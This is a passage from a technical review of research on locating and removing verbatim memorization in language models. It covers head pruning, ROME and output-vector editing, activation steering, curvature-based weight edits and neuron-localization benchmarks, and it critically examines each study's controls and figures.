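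The first term penalizes any rise in the loss above an allowance of log *r*, which was zero because *r* was set to 1. The second penalizes every head that stays on. Head *h* is on if σ(α*ₕ*), a number between 0 and 1, is above 0.5. The model's own weights did not change. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro ran 1,000 training steps and kept the setting that gave the best predictions relative to the full model.

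For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five selections. The table shows perplexity on a separate part of WikiText and the number of memorized sequences each model still recited at *k* = 32.

| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity: intact / selected / random | Recited: intact / selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 / 9.16 / 146.82 | 5,540 / 473 / 330 |
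| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 / 7.32 / 18.30 | 20,000 / 2,875 / 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 / 6.73 / 17.20 | 20,000 / 3,500 / 4,751 |

In GPT-2-XL, removing the selected heads cut recitation by 91.5%, but removing random heads cut it by 94%. The drop alone is therefore not evidence that the selected heads hold the memorized text. Only the difference in perplexity distinguishes the selected heads from the random ones, and the selected heads were chosen to produce that difference.

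The improvement in perplexity from 10.08 to 9.16 also calls for some caution, because choosing which of 1,200 heads to keep is a way of fitting the model to WikiText, even if the test articles are new. The pruned model could have become better at Wikipedia and worse at other writing. GPT-2-XL's memorized sequences come from general web pages, so a fairer check would be the pruned model's perplexity on web pages it has not memorized.

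The average gap between GPT-2-XL's top two logits fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorized text, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on non-memorized web text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro interpret this as a selective effect on memorization. This is indirect evidence, because the gap measures confidence, and a model can be just as confident about worse predictions. The gap was also much larger to begin with on memorized text, so it had more room to fall.

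The Pythia results are slightly better evidence of a selective effect. At *k* = 32, removing the selected heads reduced recitation more than removing random heads did, without harming performance on WikiText. But at *k* = 50, this advantage disappeared in Pythia-2.8B (4,770 sequences against 4,661).

### Different heads, similar suppression

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro repeated the procedure with LAMBADA, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage. They removed fewer heads than before, and different ones. With 558 heads removed, GPT-2-XL still recited 1,133 sequences at *k* = 32, and its LAMBADA accuracy was almost unchanged at about 61%. With 249 heads removed, Pythia-2.8B recited 6,995 of its 20,000 sequences. Because removing different sets of heads suppressed recitation, they conclude that memorization is spread across the attention heads and does not depend on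 a narrow group.

This is plausible, but two different sets can still share many heads. With 729 heads in one set and 558 in the other, at least 87 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads are in both, and two random sets of these sizes would share about 339. The paper doesn't report the overlap. If a small group of shared heads were essential to recitation, removing either set would stop it. One could test this by restoring only the shared heads and checking whether recitation returns.

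The random removals in Pythia give somewhat better support for distributed memory. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 249 random heads from Pythia-2.8B, it recited 7,326 sequences, close to the 6,995 after the LAMBADA-guided removal. The number of heads removed seems to matter more than which ones. But we would expect the same result if any sizeable disturbance can cause an error somewhere in a 32-token recitation, whatever the heads store.

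The random results for GPT-2-XL are not reliable enough to use here, because the paper gives identical counts for removing 729 and 558 heads (140, 330 and 910 at the three values of *k*). Five random selections of each size are unlikely to produce the same averages, so at least one set of figures is probably an error. This also makes the 330 in the table above less certain, but the Pythia models show similarly large falls, so the comparison with random heads does not depend on that figure alone.

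To explain the suppression, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro counted how often a head gave more than 95% of its attention to one position. In GPT-2-XL, this happened 1.76 times as often on memorized text as on other text before pruning, and 1.32 times as often after. In Pythia-2.8B, the ratio fell from 1.40 to 1.22. Different heads also focused on the same position more often in memorized text. The researchers suggest that many heads jointly push the model towards the memorized word, and that pruning weakens this effect.

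They describe this evidence as correlational. They did not repeat the measurements after random pruning, so the change in attention could result from losing any heads. They caution that they tested only greedy decoding, so other prompts or random sampling might still extract the text. The weights remain in place, and the feed-forward blocks may store the passages separately.

### What model families share

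Nearly all of these results come from GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, the code model StarCoder, and three generations of OLMo. They replaced one head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer, let the model recite again, and measured the share of generated tokens that changed. (The printed formula counts unchanged tokens, but their examples make clear that a higher score means more change.)

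For each type of text, such as code or legal documents, they listed the most important 20% of heads. Lists for different passages of the same type had an average overlap of between 58% and 97%, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Between types, the overlap was only 14% to 29% in most models, not far above the 11% expected by chance. So the heads that matter for reciting code are mostly different from those that matter for reciting prose, which fits Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's conclusion that no narrow group of heads is solely responsible.

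A few heads were important for nearly every type of memorized text. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, about 1.4% of heads were important for every type, whereas in Pythia 12B none were. Chen and colleagues suggest that such heads may serve memorization itself. But they ablated heads only on memorized passages, so these heads may matter for all text, memorized or not. In the smallest OLMo 1 model, replacing one first-layer head changed about 15% of the tokens on average, which could easily be due to general damage to the model.

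Chen and colleagues examined two models closely, Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B, and in both the widely shared heads were most common in the early-middle layers. They also read a provisional prediction from each layer, much as Haviv and colleagues did with idioms. In all the model families, the probability of the next token rose sharply in the later layers for both memorized and non-memorized text, though memorized tokens reached a higher probability. The late rise therefore seems to be part of how these models produce any output. Chen and colleagues propose that early layers assemble the information for a recitation and late layers turn it into a prediction. If so, bypassing the last blocks could stop a recitation even if those blocks store none of it.

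The distribution of important heads across layers depends on the model family. It is very similar across Pythia models of different sizes and across the three OLMo generations, but StarCoder differs from all the others. In Pythia 12B, the number of widely shared heads declines steadily after the early-middle layers, while OLMo 2 13B has another group of them in later layers. The location of important heads in Pythia therefore doesn't reliably predict their location in another family.

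Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to each family's training recipe, including its data. Some of the differences may also come from the memorized text each model was tested on, since different types of text depend on different heads. About 74% of the memorized sequences from Pythia 12B were code or other highly structured text, compared with 44% for OLMo 2 13B, and StarCoder's were all code. Comparing the families on code alone would show how much of the difference remains.

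## Editing a model to remove memorized text

Researchers also edit models to stop them from reciting particular passages, often after trying to locate where the model stores them. A successful edit doesn't confirm that the memory was in the edited part, because researchers have suppressed recitation by changing very different parts of a model. Stoehr and colleagues changed 0.1% of the weights, while Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed hundreds of attention heads. Studies of facts, which are easier to trace than whole passages, suggest why so many edits work.

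### Locating a fact and overwriting it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared where GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, seems to store a fact with where one can overwrite it. To locate facts they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In their example, "The Space Needle is in the city of", adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring the original output of a few neighbouring feed-forward blocks at one token brings some of it back. The tracing effect is

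$$T=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If the probability of "Seattle" returned to 0.46, *T* would be about 0.5.

They then used ROME, a method that changes the output matrix of one feed-forward block to make the model give a chosen false answer. If *p* is the probability of that answer, the success of the edit is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

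Edit success (*R*) was generally not higher where the tracing effect (*T*) was higher, so tracing did not reliably show where to edit. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in *R*, and adding *T* raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages may understate the relationship. The average *R* was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the gap between the last layer and the rest must account for much of the variance, leaving little for *T* to explain. More importantly, the high success rate means that ROME can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, even where tracing finds little sign of it. This makes sense because the layers all add to the same residual stream, so an edited block can add a vector that outweighs the original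 answer, wherever that answer came from.

The place where a fact is located therefore isn't necessarily the best place to edit it, and overwriting a fact at layer 6 doesn't prove that layer 6 stored it. Tracing may still be right about where the information is. Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task that resembles tracing, in which the edited model must give the true answer despite the noise. *T* helped predict success on this task, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

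A successful edit is probably even weaker evidence of where a memorized passage is stored. ROME has to produce a particular new answer, whereas a single wrong word can be enough to stop the model from reciting a passage. An edit is evidence of location only if it works better than an equally strong change elsewhere in the model.

### Reversing the output of neurons

In the invented model, removing neuron B did not stop the recitation because neuron C also promoted "seven". Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the same problem in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*. A model still continues "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a" in Jane Austen's words after they set a selected neuron's contribution to zero. They therefore leave the neuron's activation alone and change its output vector, its column in W₂.

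To choose neurons, the method takes a position in the memorized continuation that isn't a function word or punctuation, and finds up to five feed-forward blocks whose output favours the correct token. In each block, it selects the five neurons whose contributions are closest to the residual vector after the block. It keeps a neuron only if the correct token is among the 50 tokens that the neuron's output vector promotes most or the 50 that it suppresses most.

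The edit aims to make the neuron oppose the token 20 times as strongly as it had promoted it, while changing its effect on other tokens as little as possible. These aims conflict, because a residual vector has far fewer coordinates than there are tokens. Only a fraction *c* of the requested change takes place, which multiplies the neuron's direct contribution to the token by

$$1-21c$$

At *c* = 0.2, the factor is −3.2, so the neuron suppresses the token about three times as strongly as it had promoted it. If *c* is below about 0.048, the neuron still promotes the token, but less strongly.

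The main version of the method edits up to five vectors per passage, repeatedly choosing the position where it predicts the most suppression relative to the size of the weight change. Hakimi and colleagues tested it on 634 passages that OLMo-7B continues almost word for word for 20 tokens. They generated 21 continuations per passage, using greedy decoding, beam search (which follows several likely continuations at once) and random sampling, and counted the passage as recoverable if any of them came close to the original.

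The table compares this method with several others. REVS, an earlier method, also edits output vectors, while steering changes activations instead of weights. The last column shows how often the model could no longer correctly predict the same words in other texts.

| Intervention in OLMo-7B | Passages still recoverable | Correct predictions lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the selected output vectors | 24.45% | 19.31% |
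| Setting the same vectors to zero | 71.92% | 4.65% |
| Editing random neurons | 100% | 0.06% |
| REVS | 32.02% | 4.06% |
| Activation steering | 28.39% | 7.80% |

Setting the vectors to zero is less effective than editing them but gives better evidence of where the passages are stored. Zeroing about five of the model's 352,256 neurons made 28% of the passages unrecoverable, so those neurons evidently mattered for those passages. Editing can also suppress a passage that the model would recite without the neurons, because their reversed output counteracts everything else that promotes the memorized word.

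The comparison with random neurons is weaker than it looks because a typical random neuron receives a very small edit. The size of the edit depends on how strongly a neuron's output vector already affects the target token. A better control would choose other neurons that are active in the passage and change their contributions by the same amount.

Damage to other texts shows that the edit also partly suppresses the word itself. With up to 20 edited vectors per passage, only 2.05% of the passages remained recoverable, but the model lost 53.34% of its correct predictions of the same words elsewhere. This damage hardly affects scores on broad benchmarks. Editing five vectors for one passage changed average accuracy on three benchmarks by less than 0.4 percentage points.

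The best position to edit also depends on how the method works. In a simpler version that edits one position, choosing the rarest word left 80.76% of the passages recoverable, while choosing the word with the best predicted effect left 50%. Rare words tend to have a low *c*, which probably explains much of the difference, so the result doesn't mean that rare words matter less for recall.

REVS suppressed nearly as many passages as the five-vector method but edited quite different layers. About 48% of its changes were in OLMo-7B's last eight layers, compared with 91% for the five-vector method. The two methods' edits weren't equal, since REVS made about 376 changes per passage, but the results do show that editing different parts of the model can stop the same recitation.

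Output vector editing did not keep its advantage over REVS in three other models. In Llama 2 7B, it left 57.67% of the passages recoverable and REVS left 14%, although REVS lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by 5.44 points. Damage from successive edits can also accumulate. After OLMo-7B was edited for 100 passages in succession, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.59 to between 18.10 and 124.24, depending on the order of the edits.

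Hakimi and colleagues tested recovery using only the original opening, not paraphrased or longer prompts. In a sample of 100 passages, increasing the number of attempts from 21 to 76 raised the recoverable share from 25% to 29%. They caution that suppressing a continuation does not show that the underlying information is gone.

### Steering with randomly chosen features

For the steering result in the table, Hakimi and colleagues subtracted half the average difference between the model's activations on memorized openings and on Wikipedia text. This suppressed almost as many passages as editing output vectors, but by their measure it changed predictions on ordinary text over 100 times as much.

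Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels and steered it with sparse autoencoder features, as in *Qwen-Scope*. For each of 100 experiments, they randomly chose one of three layers, one of about 131,000 features in that layer, and a strength β between −100 and 100, without trying to find a direction related to memory. A β of 1 adds the feature at its largest observed activation.

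Recitation fell substantially at all three layers once β was above 50 or below −50. Suri and colleagues found no feature that mattered especially, and concluded that any sufficiently strong disturbance reduces memorization. For example, when they strengthened a feature for references to cats, the model answered a request for the opening of *Harry Potter* with remarks about the word "meow". Suppressing recitation by changing a feature is therefore not enough to show that the memorized text is located there.

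Steering also affected other abilities. The perplexity of the model's output, measured with GPT-2, was on average 1.9 times as high as without steering. On a paraphrasing task, the METEOR score, which measures overlap with a reference while allowing for synonyms, fell from 33.61 to 21.93 with steering at layer 31 and to 13.94 at layer 9. Reasoning scores were also higher with steering at layer 31 than at layer 9. All the memorization tests used the same prompt wording, so they don't rule out that another prompt would recover the text.

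### Correcting activations at selected positions

A more selective intervention would disturb the model only where it is recalling text. Zhang and colleagues prepare such an intervention in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*. They record the activations and loss gradients at positions where their likelihood ratio favours the target model over the less-exposed reference model. From these they calculate a probe direction *u* for detecting similar activations and a steering direction *v* for making the target's predictions less likely.

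The reference model plays no part once generation begins. At each position, the probe alone determines whether to change the activations *h*. In the version for Pythia, the correction is

$$h'=h-\beta\,\frac{\max(0,\;u\cdot h-\epsilon)}{\max(u\cdot v,\;0.001)}\,v$$

where ε is the threshold and β the strength. If the probe's response *u·h* is below the threshold, nothing changes. With β = 1, a response of 5 and a threshold of 2, the correction normally brings the response down to 2.

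This edit reduced the share of test passages that Pythia-6.9B recited from 89.31% to 6.96%, but raised its perplexity on other text from 19.46 to 29.15. For Pythia-2.8B, the share fell from 52.87% to 6.93% and perplexity rose from 21.75 to 28.26.

The correction is much less selective than the likelihood ratio it is based on. In a separate test on Pythia-2.8B, the probe triggered at least one correction in 96.9% of memorized sequences, but also in 78.4% of ordinary ones. Requiring the probe's response to exceed the threshold at two consecutive positions lowered these shares to 89.4% and 49.7% and preserved most of the suppression. In a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, the single-position version triggered corrections in every sequence, memorized or ordinary. Recitation of memorized answers fell from 99.7% to 53.8%, but accuracy also fell, from 98.2% to 77.7%, on new problems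 that the model had mostly solved without correction.

Some evidence suggests that it matters which positions are used to calculate the directions. Without intervention, small models trained on arithmetic with some corrupted examples could reproduce 34.55% of the memorized examples. Directions from the high-ratio positions reduced this to zero, directions from random positions reduced it to 18.42%, and directions from the low-ratio positions did not reduce it. Comparing positions in this way is a better control than most studies of editing provide.

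Once the directions are fixed, the positions of the corrections seem to matter less. With all corrections applied, Pythia-2.8B could still fully reproduce 8.5% of sequences. When Zhang and colleagues prevented corrections at numbers, names and function words, it could still fully reproduce 9.9%. Corrections can evidently divert a model from memorized text at many points.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on fictional customer records, then requested them in the training format, in a paraphrase and in other ways. With three copies of each record in the training data, prompts for the full record succeeded 77% to 79% of the time without intervention and at most 1% of the time with strong steering. Strong steering also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, the request in the training format still recovered 84% of the full records and every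 email address.

Steering can also reduce exact copies without reducing near copies. Weak steering of Pythia-2.8B reduced exact reproduction from 53.5% to 24.8%, while the share of inexact continuations with a very similar meaning rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Stronger steering reduced both. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the model can recite memorized text as before once someone turns the steering off.

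### Removing low-curvature directions from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead change the weights without a list of passages to forget. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a particular direction. Earlier work found high curvature around individual memorized examples, but the high-curvature directions differ from one example to the next, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts.

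If a direction in the weights has a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and 0 for 999 other texts, its average curvature is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 texts has an average of 1, ten times as high. Removing the directions with the lowest average should therefore remove much of what is specific to single passages and keep what many texts share.

Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of the feed-forward matrices in OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of training data. For each matrix *W*, they recorded its inputs and the gradients of the loss at its outputs. They then found the main directions *vⱼ* in which the inputs vary and the main directions *uᵢ* in which the gradients vary, and rewrote the matrix as

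$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$$

Each term takes the input's component along *vⱼ* and produces an output along *uᵢ*. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ is the strength of the inputs along *vⱼ* and λᵢ is the strength of the gradients along *uᵢ*. This estimate is high when the model often uses the input direction and the loss is sensitive to the output direction. The edit keeps terms in descending order of estimated curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the remaining *C*ᵢⱼ to zero.

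The separation between memorized and other text is far from complete. At the input to layer 22's feed-forward block, the lower half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text on average, while the top 10% responded 26% more strongly to other text. Both kinds of text therefore use both parts of the matrix.

The curvature edit suppressed recitation in tests with 64-token prefixes and 48-token continuations. Merullo and colleagues compared it with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of passages to learn which weights to remove. The two methods suppressed the listed passages about equally well, but the curvature edit suppressed far more of the memorized passages that weren't on the list and left the model with lower perplexity. BalancedSubnet is an inconsistent baseline, though. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it reduced recitation to 5.94% in Pythia-2.8B but left it at 86.73%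 in Pythia-6.9B.

The edit consistently harmed arithmetic and factual recall. It largely preserved logical reasoning, and in some cases improved it. It also largely preserved the ability to answer factual questions when the prompt contained the answer. Performance tended to fall more on tasks that relied more on the removed directions. Merullo and colleagues infer that arithmetic and factual recall depend on narrowly used directions, even when the model has not memorized the particular problem. The low-curvature part of the weights therefore supports these abilities as well as the recitation of memorized passages.

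The edit was about as robust as BalancedSubnet in stress tests from *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, which check whether a model can still produce text it appears to have unlearned. This doesn't show that the text can't be recovered. Merullo and colleagues think memorization is probably highly distributed, although they linked some of the relevant directions to early and late layers.

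### Why these edits do not identify a memory neuron

A direction can be spread over thousands of neurons, just as a repetition signal can be spread over many residual coordinates. If a direction has equal components in 10,000 neurons, removing an activation of 10 along it changes each neuron's activation by only 0.1. Together, these changes could stop a recitation even if no single neuron had a noticeable effect. Slonski's intervention along probe directions and the steering methods have the same limitation.

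Output vector editing comes closer to testing single neurons, but it usually changes several for each passage, chosen for their effect on particular words. Slonski looked for neurons that distinguish memorized text in general. One he found, neuron 6181, is practically off in strongly memorized text, so changing its output vector would barely affect the recitation. Testing whether recitation depends on the neuron being off would require turning it on and comparing the result with turning on other neurons whose output is equally large.

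## Experiments in which the location or the exposure is controlled

A successful edit is weak evidence of location, because nobody knows beforehand where the model stored the passage. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem by writing sentences into neurons they had chosen and checking whether localization methods could find them. Other researchers have controlled which texts a model sees and how often, or have set neurons aside for memorization before training.

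### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

Chang and colleagues call this test INJ, for injection. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The GPT-2 and Pythia models they tested had learned only from older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and picked 1% or 0.1% of its neurons at random across all layers. They then trained only these neurons' output vectors (their columns in W₂) until the average loss on the sentence fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of 95% for the correct token.

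Each localization method then selects a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer of the altered model. Its score is

$$\text{Recall}=\frac{|\Gamma\cap\hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

where Γ is the set of neurons that received the sentence and Γ̂ is the set that the method selects. If 100 neurons received the sentence and 60 of them are among those selected, the recall is 60%. Selecting 0.5% of the neurons at random gives a recall of about 0.5%.

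### Five ways to score a neuron

The most direct method, Zero-out, switches off one neuron at a time and uses the rise in the loss on the memorized text as the neuron's score:

$$A_i=L_{\text{without }i}-L$$

This requires a separate run for every neuron. For one passage in Pythia-6.9B, it took about 8.5 hours.

Integrated gradients estimates each neuron's contribution by raising the activations of a layer gradually from zero to their actual values *h*. Along the way, it adds up how strongly the probability *P* of the correct token responds to the neuron:

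$$A_i=h_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha h)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha$$

The score is the average over all tokens in the continuation, and computing it took about 43 minutes.

The activation score needs only one pass through the model, which took 0.3 seconds. It multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector *vᵢ* and averages over the *T* tokens of the continuation:

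$$A_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|h_{i,t}|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

This is the average amount that the neuron adds to the residual stream, regardless of whether the addition helps to predict the right word.

The other two methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from work on making networks smaller. They multiply each activation by a mask value *mᵢ* and train the masks while leaving the weights unchanged. Slimming minimizes

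$$L(m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

with each mask between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the passage memorized and the second pushes every mask towards zero, so the masks that stay high belong to neurons that are useful for reciting the passage. It took about 12 seconds.

Slimming leaves most masks somewhere between 0 and 1, although the later tests switch a neuron either fully on or fully off. Hard Concrete reduces this mismatch by drawing each mask at random during training:

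$$\hat m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\log m_i\right)\right)$$

Here *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts *mᵢ*. A small β makes most draws land close to 0 or 1. The method then stretches the range slightly and clips it back to between 0 and 1, so that a mask can be exactly 0 or 1. The method took about a minute.

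### How well the methods found the injected sentences

The table shows the recall when 0.1% of the neurons received the sentence and each method selected 0.5% of the neurons in every layer.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 93.7% | 68.0% | 86.7% | 82.3% |
| Slimming | 94.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% | 71.0% |
| Zero-out | 90.9% | 31.9% | 26.6% | not tested |
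| Integrated gradients | 84.8% | 29.7% | 30.2% | 39.6% |
| Activation score | 51.5% | 30.6% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Random selection | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Every method did far better than chance, and the two that train masks did best. Chang and colleagues rank the activation score last overall, but in these tests it clearly beat integrated gradients on both Pythia models. It usually did worse when 1% of the neurons received the sentence.

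The injection itself may have raised the activation score's recall. Chang and colleagues picked the neurons at random and trained only their output vectors, so the original activations contained no information about which neurons they had picked. After training, the score could distinguish these neurons only because their output vectors had become longer or because the injection had changed activations in later layers. Ranking neurons by output vector length alone would show how much of the recall comes from this side effect.

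Even a good method may have recall below 100%, because some of the chosen neurons may have contributed little to memorizing the sentence, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. This is more likely when 1% of the neurons are available than when 0.1% are, and recall was lower for the larger group. At 1%, even Hard Concrete found only 48.1% of the chosen neurons in GPT-2-XL when it selected 5% of each layer.

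Recall was also generally lower when the methods ranked all neurons together instead of layer by layer, because they gave higher scores to neurons in the bottom layers. For the activation score in GPT-2-XL, recall fell from 30.6% to 6.7%. Hiraoka and Inui's Δ could similarly be biased towards some layers.

### Removing neurons for natural passages

In their other test, DEL, Chang and colleagues used passages that the models had memorized during ordinary training. They collected 505 for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2-XL, including poems, licences, addresses and the signs of the zodiac. Given the opening of a passage, the models could reproduce the rest almost exactly. Because they did not know which neurons were responsible for the memorization, Chang and colleagues removed the ones each method selected and measured what the model forgot.

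They removed the same percentage of neurons from every layer except the lowest, where removal harms all memorized text. They measured how many tokens the model predicted correctly when given the true preceding tokens, so one mistake could not affect later predictions. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of the neurons in each of these layers. The figure before the slash is for the target passage, and the figure after it is for the other memorized passages.

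| Method | GPT-2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activation score | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random selection | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

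Hard Concrete lowered accuracy in Pythia-6.9B from almost 100% to about 42%. This may be closer to complete forgetting than it looks, because a model can predict many tokens in text it has not memorized. In Rupa and Andy's membership test, even the much smaller Pythia-70M correctly predicted 35% of the tokens in the non-memorized passages.

Training masks works best in both tests. The activation score came third on the Pythia models in the INJ results above but last in DEL. This may be because longer output vectors helped it in INJ, whereas the unaltered models in DEL offer no such clue. The activation score was also the least selective method in all three models. In Pythia-6.9B, it reduced accuracy on the target by 3.3 points for every point lost on other memorized passages, compared with 6.6 for integrated gradients.

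Zero-out does not come first, even though it scores neurons by removing them and DEL tests them the same way. The effect of removing one neuron evidently doesn't predict the effect of removing many. Chang and colleagues think the mask methods do better because they evaluate many neurons together. But these methods can still miss redundant neurons. In the invented model, either B or C is enough to produce "seven", so a trained mask would tend to keep only one of them. Removing that one would then leave the recitation intact.

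### Damage to related passages

The damage to other passages often fell on similar ones. When Chang and colleagues removed the neurons that Hard Concrete had selected for one postal address, GPT-2-XL also became much worse at other addresses. Removing neurons for a poem, a passage of Shakespeare or a Bible verse often affected the other literary texts. The methods also selected some of the same neurons for the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

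Either the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. The different methods produced similar patterns of damage, which favours shared neurons, although the methods could have the same weakness. Chang and colleagues found several web pages that quote different poems and books together, so a model may have learned some of these passages from the same documents. If the neurons are shared, no method could remove one passage by switching neurons off without damaging related ones.

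Memorized text also seems to be spread over many layers. Removing 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers of GPT-2-XL, about 300 in total, lowered accuracy on the target passage more than removing the same number from any single layer except the lowest one tested, where removal also greatly lowered accuracy on the other passages. With two of the scoring methods, removing five times as many neurons from one layer was still less effective, except in the bottom layers.

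However, DEL uses only one opening per passage, and other openings may still make the model recite it. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* tests this with a neuron-pruning method from Chang and colleagues, which removed 0.1% of the neurons in GPT-Neo 125M. With the original opening, the altered model recited an average of 4 tokens. The best result rose to 14 tokens when the opening was longer or shorter, and to 11 when some of its words were replaced with similar ones. Some of the increase comes from taking the best of many attempts, but the model evidently still retained part of the passages.

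### How the activation score differs from Cohen's d

The activation score is the closest of the five methods to Slonski's ranking. Both use activations recorded during an ordinary run, treat each neuron separately and include no causal test. But the activation score does not compare memorized text with other text. A neuron that is equally active in both can therefore get a high activation score, whereas its Cohen's d would be close to zero. This probably explains some of the damage to unrelated passages.

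The activation score also reflects how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, which Cohen's d ignores. But a neuron can have a high d because it is inactive on memorized text, which the activation score can't detect. For example, Slonski's neuron 6181 separates memorized tokens very well, yet its activation score on them would be close to zero because it is practically off there.

The biggest difference is that Chang and colleagues scored neurons for one passage at a time, while Slonski looked for neurons that respond to memorized text in general. DEL counts any loss of other memorized passages as damage. If all recitation depended on one neuron, removing it would affect every passage and the neuron would look unselective. The poor result for the activation score therefore doesn't directly test Slonski's neurons.

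INJ would be an even worse test of Cohen's d, because injection changes the neurons' output vectors, which Cohen's d ignores, and leaves their input weights unchanged. A better test, which no one seems to have run, would compare one naturally memorized passage with several similar, unmemorized ones, rank the neurons in each layer by d, and remove the highest-ranked.

### Inserting passages during training

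Huang and colleagues controlled what the model saw and let training determine where it stored the text. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on the original data in the original order. For one copy, they replaced some training examples with new passages at regular intervals. The other copy shows what the model would have been like without these passages, which is very hard to establish for text memorized in the original training.

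The experiment used 100 passages of 256 tokens from news, Wikipedia, scientific papers, computer code and novels, all published after the Pile's cutoff date. It also used a copy of each passage with the tokens in random order. Memorization was measured as the longest correct continuation the model produced when prompted with 8 to 64 tokens from any part of a passage.

Pythia-6.9B did not come close to memorizing a passage after one exposure. With 128 examples per training batch, it reproduced at most about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. Larger batches reduced the number of tokens it reproduced from ordinary passages, and Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per batch. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage after seeing it once.

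Models can recite some passages that are very rare in the training data, which seems to contradict this. Huang and colleagues examined the rarest 6% of the memorized sequences they had sampled from Pythia-6.9B. Of these, 54% followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, 21% were variants of other text, 17% continued a pattern such as a number series, and 8% combined common phrases. In some cases, the model could produce the text, or something very close to it, before it was trained on that example. Studies that count exact copies can therefore overestimate how much a model memorizes from rare text.

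More capable models learned the inserted passages more easily. Later checkpoints generally memorized longer stretches than earlier ones, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model memorized more after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40. In most tests, ordinary passages were also easier to memorize than shuffled ones. These results make sense if the model only has to store what it can't already predict. A token with a prior probability of 1/8 would require 3 bits of additional information, while one with a probability of 1/1,024 would require 10.

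### What later words depend on

In the patching experiment described earlier, Huang and colleagues replaced the residual vector at one token of the opening and in one layer at a time. If *pₗ* is how often the model still predicts the memorized token after a replacement at location *l*, the dependence of token *t* on the opening is

$$d_t=1-\min_l p_l$$

A score of 1 means that there is a location where the replacement always changes the prediction. (The printed formula has a maximum instead of a minimum, but then the first token would not always score 1, as the paper says it does.)

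Fewer tokens depended on the opening as the recitation continued. Many depended instead on a grammatically related word, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one. In passages without a clear structure, tokens depended more on rare words. Most tokens that depended on the opening were sensitive to replacements as late as the middle layers, where the vectors represent more than a word's identity.

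These results are good evidence that no single vector in the opening holds the whole passage, but weaker evidence that the other tokens don't depend on the opening at all. If two words in the opening carry the same information, replacing only one leaves that information available in the other. Replacing several words at once would show how much of the apparent independence comes from this redundancy.

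### Running memorized states through an unexposed model

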